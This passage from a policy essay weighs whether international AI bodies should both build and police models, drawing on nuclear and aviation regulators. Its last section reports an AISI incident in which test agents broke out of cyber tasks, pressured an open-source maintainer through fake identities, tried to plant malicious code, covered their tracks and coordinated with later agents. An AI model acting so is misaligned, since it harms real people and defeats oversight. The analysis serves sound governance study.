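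The Baruch Plan's failure offers little evidence about merging building and policing, because nobody ever tried it. The preface to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's study *The Baruch Plan* notes that the attempt failed and that the arms race followed, but that sequence doesn't show whether an Authority would have prevented the race. The Authority might have been very well informed, or it might have become an enormous, secretive power company that no government could control.

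The consultants were also too confident about how much time they had. They said most people expected the American lead to change profoundly within five to twenty years. The Soviet test came less than three and a half years after they finished writing.

### The IAEA and Euratom

In December 1953, President Eisenhower made a much more modest proposal. Countries would give some of their nuclear material to an international bank, which would keep it safe and put it to peaceful use. According to Belfield, negotiators scaled back even this plan and created the IAEA instead.

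The agency has a dual mandate. Article II of its statute requires it to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity" and to ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its help for military purposes. The IAEA therefore trains staff, advises governments, helps countries use radiation in medicine and farming, and sends out inspectors. It does not build or own power reactors. Its closest equivalent to Eisenhower's bank is a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which members can buy from if their normal supply fails.

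This is a much weaker combination than the one the consultants wanted. The IAEA leaves the dangerous work under national control, so its inspectors have to tell a peaceful enrichment plant from the beginnings of a weapons programme, a task the consultants considered hopeless. But the weaker design made it possible to create the agency. Governments did not have to give up their reactors or their uranium, and countries without nuclear experts had a reason to join, because the agency would help them. The agency could also apply its first safeguards to the projects it was helping, where the host country had invited it in.

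Six European countries chose something in between. The Euratom treaty, which they signed in Rome in March 1957, covers research, supply and safeguards together:

- Euratom runs research centres of its own, now part of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, and can set up joint undertakings for large projects. One of these built JET, the fusion experiment in England.
- A supply agency has the first option on nuclear material that members produce and the exclusive right to sign contracts for imports. The community formally owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in civil use, although the companies that hold them may use them freely within the rules.
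- Commission inspectors check that companies use nuclear material only for the purposes they have declared. If a company breaks the rules, the Commission can warn it, withdraw financial or technical help, put it under outside administration for up to four months, or take the material away.

Euratom can act directly against a company, whereas the IAEA deals with states. Euratom has this power because its members already belong to a legal order with courts that they obey. Even so, the treaty exempts material meant for defence, an exemption that was essential for France.

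Euratom is the closest real test of the consultants' idea, but only a partial one, because companies and governments built most of Europe's reactors and Euratom never had a monopoly on dangerous work. Its members were also not equally committed to its three functions, even though one treaty covered them all. In the 1960s the joint research programme ran into trouble because members preferred to back their own reactor designs, while the safeguards carried on.

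The arrangement has been useful because scientists at the Joint Research Centre develop methods that Euratom's inspectors use to measure nuclear material. The two groups can share expertise while working in different departments of the Commission, under different managers. An international AI body could copy this arrangement more easily than it could copy the Atomic Development Authority.

### Belfield's agency and his joint laboratory

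Belfield takes the dual mandate directly from the IAEA. Besides inspecting, his International AI Agency would promote research and help countries get access to advanced AI. The help might include training, computing infrastructure and joint projects that use AI for public goods. The agency would try to make frontier development safe rather than prevent it.

He does not say which governments would pay for this. The promotional half of the job would also be harder than it was in 1957, when few countries could obtain a reactor without outside help. Billions of people already use AI, as Ho and colleagues point out, and companies are eager to sell it to more. An agency would have to offer something the market doesn't, such as subsidised computing power or models that work well in neglected languages. Ho and colleagues also warn that poorer countries face obstacles much more basic than access,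 since people need education, infrastructure and local businesses that can use the technology.

French officials have suggested putting these jobs in separate bodies. Before the 2025 Paris summit, its head, Anne Bouverot, called for a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest and a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing in developing countries. She also wanted a World AI Organization to set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them. Belfield cites all three as support for a dual mandate, but they would equally support leaving promotion to a fund and standards to a regulator.

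An earlier version of his plan also included a second institution, the single training facility described in the Future of Life Institute's July 2024 grant summary. This laboratory would distribute its models under the agency's supervision.

The laboratory would have given countries a reason to accept the agency's rules, and the agency would have made it safer to share what the laboratory built. Most of the dangerous work would have happened in a place that inspectors already knew. This arrangement is close to the consultants' 1946 plan, except that the builders and the inspectors would have had different employers.

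By the time Belfield published his paper that September, the laboratory had shrunk to the US-led allied partnership. He attributes the change mainly to the military importance of frontier AI. Rival powers can work together at CERN or on the International Space Station because these are primarily scientific projects, but a stolen model would be as useful to the thief as to its makers. Belfield cites Klaus Fuchs, a Manhattan Project physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, as a worry in every discussion of this kind. Fuchs was a British citizen, so even a project limited to close allies could not be sure its staff were loyal.

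The narrower version is more realistic, but it removes part of the connection between the two bodies. The agency could no longer offer every compliant country a share in the best models, because the allies would control them. It could offer permission to buy advanced chips, which is valuable to Saudi Arabia but of little use to a country that cannot afford a large data centre.

Belfield recognises the gap. He mentions the moral case for sharing with the rest of the world, which bears some of the risk, but notes that states more often share as part of a bargain. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity, for example, countries give access to their genetic resources in return for a share of the benefits. He thinks researchers still need to work out what poorer countries could offer in a similar deal over AI.

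### What Ho and colleagues would merge

Ho and colleagues discuss mergers only briefly. They call the AI Safety Project and their expert panel, the Commission on Frontier AI, "an obvious pairing". The panel could start doing research to fill gaps in the evidence, or the Project could start summarising the science for governments. They also expect the Frontier AI Collaborative, which would give countries access to advanced models, to do safety research anyway. With more money, it could become a leading safety laboratory.

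These mergers make sense because the staff would need similar skills and none of the bodies could compel anyone to act. An expert panel that runs its own experiments may become too attached to its results, but it has no power to fine a rival laboratory that disagrees with them.

Ho and colleagues do not propose merging the Advanced AI Governance Organization, their regulator, with any of the laboratories. They give no explicit reason, but their choice of historical models may hint at one. The consultants of 1946 meant the Atomic Development Authority to do both jobs, but Ho and colleagues list it as a precedent only for the Collaborative, which would hold a dangerous technology. Their precedent for the regulator is the IAEA.

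They do want the regulator and the Collaborative to help each other. A country might have to join the regulatory regime before it could use the Collaborative's models, and the Collaborative could keep out states that were likely to use AI for war. Its models could help monitor compliance with the rules, repair weaknesses in critical computer systems and detect misuse of other AI systems. Its scientists would also be able to start studying dangers before they appeared elsewhere.

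This last benefit exists only if the Collaborative is close to the frontier. But Ho and colleagues note that a model capable of defending the world against dangerous AI would probably be dangerous itself, and that the more widely the Collaborative shared it, the more likely it would be to leak.

### Four designs compared

The proposals and precedents fall into four arrangements.

| | One body that builds and polices | One body that promotes and polices | Two linked bodies | Two unlinked bodies |
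|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Atomic Development Authority | IAEA; Belfield's agency | Belfield's earlier pair | CERN and the IAEA |
| Functions | Does the dangerous work, licenses the rest and inspects | Sets standards, inspects and helps members use the technology | A laboratory builds and shares; a watchdog inspects it and everyone else | Each body does its own job under its own treaty |
| Flow of information | Direct, within one staff | From members' reports, inspections and aid projects | Through agreed channels | Through publications and personal contacts |
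| Incentive to join | A share in a technology that no member may develop alone | Technical help and wider trade | Access to the laboratory's models for states that comply | Each body has to attract members by itself |
| Independence of the watchdog | None from the builder | No models of its own to defend, but an interest in wider use | Depends on separate money, staff and leadership | Greatest |

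Euratom falls between the first two columns because it does research and owns material but leaves most building to others. Among the AI plans, Forethought's project, which would license its own competitors, is closest to the Atomic Development Authority.

A single agency that both develops AI and enforces the rules on it would be better informed than two linked bodies, but less independent. Its inspectors would hear about new training methods directly from colleagues, but they would also have to judge the work of those colleagues and of their employer's rivals. Governments have broken up national regulators with similar conflicts of interest, including the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1974.

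The IAEA's history suggests that an agency that both promotes and polices a technology is the easiest kind to found, because members get something they want and keep control of their own industry. Its weakness is that it learns about new technology mostly from the people it regulates, which is why the consultants thought an inspectorate would fail.

Two unlinked bodies have a practical advantage that the table does not show. Each can begin when its own supporters are ready, and one can fail without ending the other. States could found a laboratory while still arguing about inspectors, or the reverse. But the watchdog might learn of the laboratory's discoveries only after publication, and the laboratory would have good reasons not to publish the most important ones.

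Linking two bodies looks the most promising in theory, because it offers much of the knowledge that comes with a merger without making the inspectors work for the builders. It also involves the most negotiation, since states would have to agree on two bodies and on the terms between them. A poor link can be worse than none. If the laboratory paid part of the watchdog's budget, for example, the two would be separate mainly in name.

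### Links between a laboratory and a watchdog

The simplest link is shared data. According to Belfield, a joint project would have to tell its members when a training run would happen, how long it would last, and how much compute and what data it would use. The laboratory could send the same record to the watchdog. Inspectors could then compare their monitoring equipment's readings with the record and learn what a large run looks like from outside. Above all, the laboratory could warn them when a better algorithm had made a compute threshold obsolete.

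Less information should flow from the watchdog to the laboratory. An effective watchdog would hold confidential information about many companies, and a laboratory that built its own models would be competing with some of them. Companies would be unlikely to let inspectors in if they thought the laboratory would learn their methods. The watchdog could still pass on reports of accidents and general weaknesses, which the laboratory needs for its research and which reveal much less.

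Access can reward compliance. Ho and colleagues suggest offering safe technology to states that accept strict regulation or limit their military use of AI. Belfield adds that states might have to join his chip agreement before entering the allied project, so a country would gain or lose several benefits together.

The reward would work only if the laboratory offered something that states could not rent from a company and that the laboratory could take back, which rules out copies of the weights. The more a country relied on the model, the harder it would be to withdraw access. If an adverse report would cause a country's hospitals to lose their software, its government would press the inspectors hard to soften the report. A sensible agreement would probably protect existing public services and withhold new models first.

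The watchdog could also inspect the laboratory, as Belfield's agency would inspect the allied project. These inspections would be useful even if the laboratory behaved perfectly, because private developers would be more willing to accept rules that the public laboratory also had to follow. The watchdog could also test new inspection methods at the laboratory before using them on private companies, which might sue.

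The watchdog could have the power to block training runs as well as inspect them. One of the chip features Belfield discusses, multiparty control, would prevent a training run from starting until every party had approved it cryptographically. He compares this to giving each party a veto. If the watchdog held one of the keys, it could stop a run before it began, which the IAEA cannot do to a reactor. But a political dispute that paralysed the watchdog would then paralyse the laboratory as well.

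Belfield's version has a more basic flaw. Since he expects China to stay outside the agency, much the same countries would run both bodies, and the inspectors would answer to the governments whose project they were inspecting. Allies could still use the inspectors to monitor the United States, but China would have little reason to trust the results. Belfield also suggests direct monitoring by rival states, which would partly address this problem, and the laboratory could send those states edited versions of its risk assessments and test results. These arrangements would probably reassure China more than the agency would, but they would also bring Chinese inspectors closer to the technology that the project was trying to protect.

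Finally, the two bodies could lend each other staff. The consultants of 1946 wanted the same people to move between research and inspection, because scientists who knew the latest techniques would notice things that a professional auditor would miss. Lending staff would give two separate bodies some of this benefit. A researcher might spend two years with the watchdog and then return to the laboratory, much as Ho and colleagues would let company scientists hold a second post at their safety project. This would also make the watchdog's work more attractive, since young scientists would not have to give up research to do it.

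Secondment would need firm rules. A researcher on loan should not inspect her own team's models or those of a company she hopes to join, and she would have to keep confidential information to herself when she returned to her usual job. The fewer people understood frontier AI, the harder these rules would be to keep, because almost every qualified inspector would have worked with someone whose models were being inspected.

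## Can a body police what it builds or promotes?

The objection to having one body both promote a technology and police it is that, if its budget, reputation or mission depends on the technology's success, it has a reason to decide that the technology is safe enough to use. An inspector may be tempted to judge a former colleague's model too leniently, and an organisation judging its own model faces the same temptation with much more at stake.

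This can happen even when everyone is honest. Suppose a laboratory is about to release a model that might cause a disaster, and the disaster would do the world a thousand times as much harm as a delay. Someone who weighed all the harms equally would release the model only if the chance of disaster was below one in a thousand. But the laboratory's managers feel all the harm of a delay, because their members are angry and they have missed a deadline. They might feel only a tenth of the harm of a disaster, since most of it would fall on strangers. A chance of one in a hundred would then look acceptable to them, and they would believe they had been careful while taking ten times too much risk.

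The same reasoning counts against a pure watchdog. It gets blamed for disasters but gets no credit for useful models, so its staff will tend to refuse some models that would do more good than harm. Separating the watchdog from the laboratory therefore replaces a bias towards approval with a bias towards refusal. This makes sense mainly where a wrong approval does more harm than a wrong refusal, which is plausible for frontier AI because a watchdog can reverse a refusal but nobody can recall leaked weights.

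The temptation also depends on how deeply the body is involved with the technology:

- A body that assists gives advice, training or equipment to people who have already chosen to use the technology.
- A body that promotes has a duty to get more people to use it.
- A body that funds pays for the technology or earns money from it, so a refusal affects its accounts.
- A body that builds would have to find fault with its own staff's work.

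### Four regulators that governments reformed

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was responsible for making nuclear weapons, developing and subsidising civilian reactors, and licensing the companies that wanted to run them. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946* (Walker, 2000), an official history, calls these roles "in many respects inseparable and incompatible". The commission's officials had a reason to be strict, because they knew that a bad accident could destroy the young industry. But they also feared that strict rules would scare off investors. Commissioner Willard Libby warned in 1955 that unnecessary regulation might kill nuclear power before it was born.

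In January 1956, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a much less familiar design than the usual water-cooled reactor, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts told the commissioners in an internal report that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The commissioners granted a construction permit anyway. They could still have refused an operating licence later, but by then the utilities would have spent their money. According to Walker, the case soon made people question the AEC's whole regulatory programme. In 1966 some of the reactor's fuel melted, although very little radiation escaped.

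The AEC tried separating the two jobs internally. In 1961 it gave regulation its own director, apart from the general manager who ran the development work, and in 1963 it moved the two staffs to different places. This did not satisfy the critics, and in 1973 the commission asked for a legal separation. A report by the Senate Committee on Government Operations, *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), describes the split as a response to growing criticism of a "basic conflict" between regulating the industry and developing technology for it. Congress was also responding to an energy shortage and wanted to bring scattered energy research together in one agency.

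President Ford signed the act in October 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and a separate research agency opened the following January, as Wellock and Boyle (2025) recount in *Atomic Fission*. The NRC inherited many of the old regulator's staff and some of its attitudes. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC's work. In 2024 Congress moved partway back toward promotion by telling the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy.

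The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a duty to promote aviation but did not build aircraft. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. Accident investigators had recommended smoke detectors and fire suppression for that type of cargo hold after a fire in 1988, and they put part of the blame for the crash on the FAA for not requiring them. The FAA had decided that the benefit didn't justify the expense. This is weak evidence that the duty to promote aviation caused the failure, because any regulator has to compare costs and benefits.

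Congress removed that duty five months after the crash. The legislators who agreed the final text said they were addressing public perceptions and did not expect the FAA to change its organisation or functions. Regulators can get too close to an industry even without a legal duty to promote it. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, congressional investigators found that the FAA had left much of the safety checking to Boeing's own employees and that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own engineers in Boeing's favour.

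The Minerals Management Service leased offshore areas to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them, and policed the safety of their drilling. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed eleven workers and started the largest marine oil spill in American history. A presidential commission concluded that the service had put revenue before safety. It also found that the service had too little money and too few experts to oversee drilling in deep water, shortages that would have weakened an independent regulator too.

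Within a month of the explosion, the interior secretary ordered the service split into three bodies, for leasing, safety and revenue. This removed the conflict but did not supply the missing skills. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that the new safety bureau had still not corrected long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement.

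Japan's nuclear safety agency was part of the industry ministry, which promoted nuclear power. A commission appointed by the Japanese parliament found that the regulators and the power company TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the Fukushima Daiichi plant could cut off all its electricity. The regulators did not make TEPCO fix this, and in March 2011 a tsunami cut off the plant's electricity. The commission blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the company. This is stronger evidence than the American cases, because the regulators knew about the particular danger and let it continue.

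Japan's new Nuclear Regulation Authority, outside the industry ministry, took over in 2012. In 2024 it refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because an active fault might lie underneath, its first refusal under the stricter standards adopted after the Fukushima accident. That decision suggests that separation can make a regulator firmer, but the standards, the law and public opinion had all changed, so separation alone can't explain it.

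### Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety

Japan had already promised to keep its nuclear regulator independent when it joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which took effect in 1996. Article 8 requires each state to give its regulator enough authority, competence, money and staff, and to take "appropriate steps to ensure an effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy.

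The article does not define "effective", and the convention relies on states to report on themselves and question one another at review meetings. A regulator could therefore remain for years inside a ministry that promoted the industry, under a treaty that seemed to forbid it. A similar article for AI would need to be much more specific about who appoints and can dismiss the head of the watchdog, and who funds it.

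Article 8 also applies only to national regulators, so it does not cover the IAEA itself.

### Does the IAEA disprove the objection?

The IAEA has combined promotion and inspection since 1957 without a scandal like those that led governments to reform the four regulators. Belfield wants to copy this combination and thinks the two jobs help each other. He argues that common safeguards in the 1950s helped win public support for nuclear energy and gave the industry confidence. A promoter who accepts this argument will want strict inspections.

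Inside the agency, the inspectors work in a Department of Safeguards. Other departments look after nuclear energy, the uses of nuclear science in fields such as medicine and farming, technical cooperation, and safety and security. Each has its own deputy director general, but they all report to one Director General. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets out what each kind of work will cost in 2026, in millions of euros:

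| Work | Regular operating budget | All sources |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear verification | 171.4 | 223.7 |
| Nuclear power, fuel cycle and science | 47.7 | 91.3 |
| Nuclear techniques for development and the environment | 48.5 | 152.8 |
| Management of technical cooperation | 31.1 | 34.6 |
| Nuclear safety and security | 42.8 | 139.1 |
| Policy, management and administration | 94.6 | 117.3 |
| Total | 436.1 | 758.9 |

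The agency spends heavily on both halves of its mandate, verification and promotion. Verification gets 39% of the regular budget, while the three promotional lines (power, techniques and technical cooperation) together get 29%. In the right-hand column, which also counts voluntary gifts, aid projects, capital spending and some plans that are still unfunded, the promotional lines come to about €279 million, more than verification. The label "promotional" is a little unfair to some of this work, which includes treating cancer and managing radioactive waste.

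Combining the two roles also creates a budget problem, separate from the risk of biased inspectors. In February 2026 the G-77 and China (2026), a coalition of developing countries, asked for a balance between promotional and other spending, and for technical aid targets to change in line with the regular budget. The request is reasonable, because developing countries joined partly for that aid. But a government that wants more inspectors may then have to pay for more aid too, even in a year when only the inspectors' workload has grown. The agency's Director General says that it already applies safeguards to a record amount of nuclear material, while its regular budget for 2026 stays the same as in 2025.

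Critics and defenders of the IAEA's independence can both cite cases. In 1993 the agency reported North Korea to the Security Council after inspectors found that the country's declared plutonium did not match their samples. In March 2003 its Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the council that documents about Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were not authentic. This contradicted the United States, the agency's largest funder, less than two weeks before the US invaded Iraq. The IAEA has also refused to assure the world that Iran's nuclear programme is exclusively peaceful, and has complained about the country's stockpile of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

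In June 2026 the IAEA's board of governors commended the agency's "professional, independent and impartial efforts" in Iran (IAEA, 2026). This is poor evidence of independence, because the resolution came from governments that were pressing Iran to comply. The earlier decision to contradict Washington is much better evidence.

Critics can cite Iraq, which ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. Reluctance to offend a member might have contributed to the failure, but the inspectors' lack of any right to search elsewhere is enough to explain it. A better example for the critics is the IAEA's 1959 agreement with the World Health Organization to consult each other on subjects in which both had a substantial interest. Anti-nuclear campaigners say this let a promoter of nuclear power influence research on the health effects of radiation. The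 WHO denies that it gave up its independence.

The two sets of cases involve different kinds of findings. An inspector who catches a state diverting uranium accuses that state without harming the nuclear industry, and catching cheats even makes nuclear trade easier to defend. A finding that a reactor design is unsafe, or that radiation harms more people than expected, counts against the technology itself. An agency that promotes a technology therefore has a reason to suppress findings that the technology is dangerous, but hardly any reason to suppress findings that a state has misused it.

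An AI watchdog would have to look for undeclared training runs and decide whether models were safe to release. The first task is roughly what IAEA inspectors do, and a duty to promote AI might do it little harm. The second is closer to the AEC's work, so the IAEA's good record would offer little reassurance. The IAEA also builds no power reactors, so it has never had to rule against a reactor of its own.

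### A test failed in the last week

Suppose a joint laboratory has promised 30 member states a new model by a set date. Hospitals have trained their staff to use it, and several ministers have announced the date. The laboratory's rules forbid release if expert testers get usable help with making a biological weapon in more than 1 of 100 attempts. A week before the release date, the testers get such help in 6 of 100 attempts.

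The developers object that the testers used unrealistic methods. By Wednesday they have added a filter that blocks dangerous answers, and in a hurried second test the testers succeed only once in 100 attempts. This proves little, because one success in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 5 in 100. And if the members are to receive copies of the weights, somebody could remove the filter.

Under a single director, the result reaches everyone who needs it within hours. Testers and developers can examine the training data together and may well find the cause by the end of the week. The director can postpone the release, and a good one would. But she also promised the ministers their model, and she decides which test counts. She could accept Wednesday's result and never tell anyone outside the laboratory about Monday's.

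If testing and development are separate departments, the head of testing can refuse to sign off. The director can overrule him, but only openly, and the laboratory's governing board can later ask why. How much this helps depends on the terms of his contract. If the director can dismiss him, or if he hopes to run the development department, he may agree that the filter is good enough. He is in a much stronger position if the board appointed him for a fixed term and he can report to it directly. The AEC had separate departments for more than a decade, but the same commissioners oversaw both and were responsible for the success of nuclear power as well as its safety.

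A separate watchdog has no delivery date to meet, but it first has to find out about the failure. The laboratory would need a legal duty to send it every result, including tests that the developers dispute. The watchdog would then want its own experts to repeat the test, which could easily take longer than the five days left. If it has not decided by Monday, the release must either go ahead or wait. If the release goes ahead by default, the laboratory can release a model before the watchdog decides by reporting the failure late. If it waits, a slow or understaffed watchdog can delay useful models. In this case waiting seems right, because a hospital can keep its old software for another month.

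Separating the watchdog from the laboratory would also leave one conflict of interest, because the same governments could still own both, and they all want the model. The ministers who announced the date probably belong to governments that fund the watchdog and vote for its director, so they would lobby her instead of the laboratory.

### Who inspects a sole developer?

This pressure would be worst if the laboratory had a monopoly. A private company that hides a dangerous flaw has to worry about competitors who might find it, customers who might leave and courts that might award damages. A sole developer would have no competitors, and its customers would have nowhere else to go. If states set it up as an international organisation, it would probably also be immune from lawsuits in national courts, as such organisations usually are. An inspector would have to make up for all these missing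 checks.

The American nuclear weapons complex shows how self-regulation can fail. The 1974 reform separated the regulation of civilian reactors from their promotion, but the plants that made bombs stayed with the research agency and then with the Department of Energy. The department therefore largely policed a secret monopoly that it owned. In June 1989 the FBI raided its Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which made plutonium parts for bombs, and the contractor that ran the plant later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. Congress had created an outside safety board the year before. The board cannot give the department orders, but it publishes recommendations that the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject.

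An AI monopoly would be harder to inspect than this, because most people with the necessary skills would already work for it. Some researchers whom Hatz reviews propose that private auditors check a developer's management and security, while a public body tests its models for the most serious dangers. That division suits an industry with many developers, but an auditing firm whose only possible client was the joint laboratory would be afraid of losing that client.

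Rival states would be the most suspicious inspectors. They could read any edited test results the laboratory sent them, and they could also question the testers without having access to the model's weights. They might not believe the answers, but they could still object before a release.

### Budgets, appeals, inspectors and vetoes

A separate budget is the easiest remedy to write into a treaty. The watchdog should not be funded from the laboratory's income, because every release would then increase its budget, much as every lease made the Minerals Management Service more important. Fixed-formula contributions from states are better, but states do not always pay them. The EU complained in 2026 that €124.2 million in regular contributions to the IAEA, nearly a third of the total for 2025, was still unpaid.

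Donations can fill the gap, but they can also give donors influence over the watchdog. APLN, a network of experts and former officials in the Asia-Pacific region, notes in *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* that the IAEA has come to depend more on voluntary money. The United States has long been a major donor, and China is now a significant one. APLN warns that such money needs careful management to avoid upsetting the balance between members' interests. These two countries would probably also be the largest donors to an AI watchdog, and they have the most to fear from it. A reserve that covered a year or two of inspections would protect the watchdog better than a promise of independence.

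An outside appeal panel could settle disputes like the one over the failed test, but testers and member states need the same right to appeal as the laboratory. If only the laboratory could appeal, the panel would review refusals but never approvals, so it could only make the watchdog more lenient. The model should stay locked up until the panel decides. Publishing expert advice would also help, because advice is harder to ignore when the public can read it. In 1957, after the dispute over the Detroit reactor, Congress required the AEC to publish its safety experts' reports on reactor applications. An AI panel would have to leave out anything that explained how to make a weapon.

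Rotating inspectors from different countries would stop them from becoming too friendly with the laboratory's staff, but it would not make them neutral. An inspector from a member state may want her country to get the model on time, while one from a country with its own AI companies may welcome a delay. Mixed teams would offset some of this bias. The laboratory must also have no say in who inspects it. Under IAEA safeguards, states may reject individual inspectors, and in 2023 Iran used this right to bar several of the agency's most experienced ones. Frequent rotation also sacrifices experience, because an inspector who leaves after a year may only just have learned where to look.

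A member veto would address the bias most directly, because any one state could stop a release that the others were too eager to approve. But a government could also use its veto as blackmail, holding up a medical model until it got a better deal on fishing rights. A milder version could follow Intelsat's old rule, which let members with a modest share of the votes delay certain decisions for 60 days but not block them for ever. In the failed-test case, 60 days would be enough for a proper second test. No single member should be able to force a release that the testers had refused.

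These remedies do little if the watchdog does not hear about the failed test. Requiring the laboratory to report every dangerous result immediately, and protecting employees who report one themselves, would probably prevent more harm than a veto.

### What evidence would settle the question?

People remember the four regulators because they failed, so the list may be more persuasive than it should be. A fair comparison would include merged regulators that worked well and separate ones that did badly. It would also account for money and expertise, which were scarce at the Minerals Management Service both before and after the split. Hatz finds that scholars of nuclear history give similar warnings about their own field, where they often have only one case and can't know what would have happened otherwise.

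AI offers a better experiment, because two teams can test the same model. Developers already test their own models before release, and Britain's AI Security Institute tests some of them too. Researchers could collect the cases where one team found a model acceptable and the other did not. If each team were equally likely to be the lenient one, these disagreements should split about evenly. In a set of 40, the developer would be the lenient one at least 30 times by chance only about once in a thousand such sets.

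Such a result would show that the teams differ but not which one is right, since the outside testers might be too cautious. Researchers would need to follow the released models to see whether the dangers the outsiders reported turned up in use. They would also have to compare teams with similar skills and access, because a team that lacked either might miss dangers and wrongly appear lenient.

A joint laboratory could run the same comparison from its first model. Its founders would have to agree beforehand to keep both sets of results, including any that a director overruled. If several years of records showed no consistent bias, the case for separating the two jobs would be much weaker than the history of nuclear regulation suggests.

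## Can a watchdog be competent without building models?

A watchdog can be perfectly impartial and still fail, if its staff cannot tell a dangerous model from a safe one. The consultants of 1946 thought that inspectors who did no research would soon know less than the people they inspected. An AI watchdog may therefore have to do research too, but "research" covers four kinds of work that differ enormously in cost and risk:

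- Test design: finding out what a finished model can do and tends to do, for instance whether it can break into a company's network.
- Verification tools: ways to check a claim about a model or a data centre, such as how much compute a training run used.
- Safety methods: ways to make models behave reliably and to stop people from misusing them.
- Frontier training: building the most capable models, which takes far more chips and money than the rest.

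A watchdog needs to be able to test models, because otherwise it would have to rely entirely on what developers told it. It is much less clear that it needs to train frontier models, and doing so would bring back the conflict of interest that separation avoids.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) provides the best evidence, because it tests frontier models that others have built. The government set it up in 2023. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, it is the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates the leading models.

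AISI's researchers have found flaws that developers missed. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic gave their models to researchers at AISI and its American counterpart, who discovered new vulnerabilities and ways to attack the models. AISI says the companies provided the access this work required, including unpublished tools and details of safeguards. Both the companies and the institute have reasons to praise the arrangement, but a company gains little by inventing flaws in its own product.

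The institute has serious limits, however. It has no regulatory power, and its researchers do not learn how developers train the top models, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It also shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, so outside scientists cannot check that part of its work. Staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there.

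AISI kept testing new models in 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Its cyber tests that year showed in general terms that an AI agent can pursue a hacking task through many steps on its own, and that it will sometimes go far beyond the task to complete it. Learning the latter did some damage to AISI's reputation.

### What happened in the July tests

In July 2026 AISI ran seven models, 122 times in all, to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where agents practise hacking. The agents had open internet access so they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. They stopped all the runs within an hour.

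According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run.

In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project that the public uses. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent people messages and files to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

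Mythos 5 therefore broke out of its task in 9 of its 43 runs, about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. These are poor estimates of how often either model would break out elsewhere. A mistake in some prompts led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task by permitted means, though agents also misbehaved in runs without this mistake. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents followed these instructions.

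The episode is evidence both for and against AISI's competence. Its researchers documented a kind of deception they had never seen before in the real world, without knowing how either company had trained its model. But the activity began on 25 July and nobody noticed for three days, because AISI had no system for watching the runs as they happened. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of giving earlier models open internet access and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

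Experience of training frontier models would probably not have prevented this. OpenAI and Anthropic have a lot of that experience, and agents reached other organisations' systems during their evaluations too. AISI lacked practice in containing a very capable agent, and a watchdog can get that practice by working with other people's models. AISI has since started to build tighter network controls and live monitoring.

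Knowing how the model was trained would be more useful for explaining what the agent did. AISI cannot yet tell when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or to what extent it thought the exercise was fictional. The answer may depend on what the model encountered in training, which its developer knows but AISI does not. AISI is investigating with both companies, but relies on them to volunteer what they know.

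### Access on Washington's terms

In 2026, AISI was limited more by its dependence on developers' goodwill than by not having its own model. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. His letter appears in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

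Later that month the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to a Politico story that ITPro cites. A British official confirmed the report, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. It was a request, but neither company could easily ignore it. A senior American official defended it by saying that "they're American companies".

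The administration reversed the policy in October. American developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the White House, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the change on 12 October. Asked by a reporter whether it would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", NDTV Profit reported. Before the reversal, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, had called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

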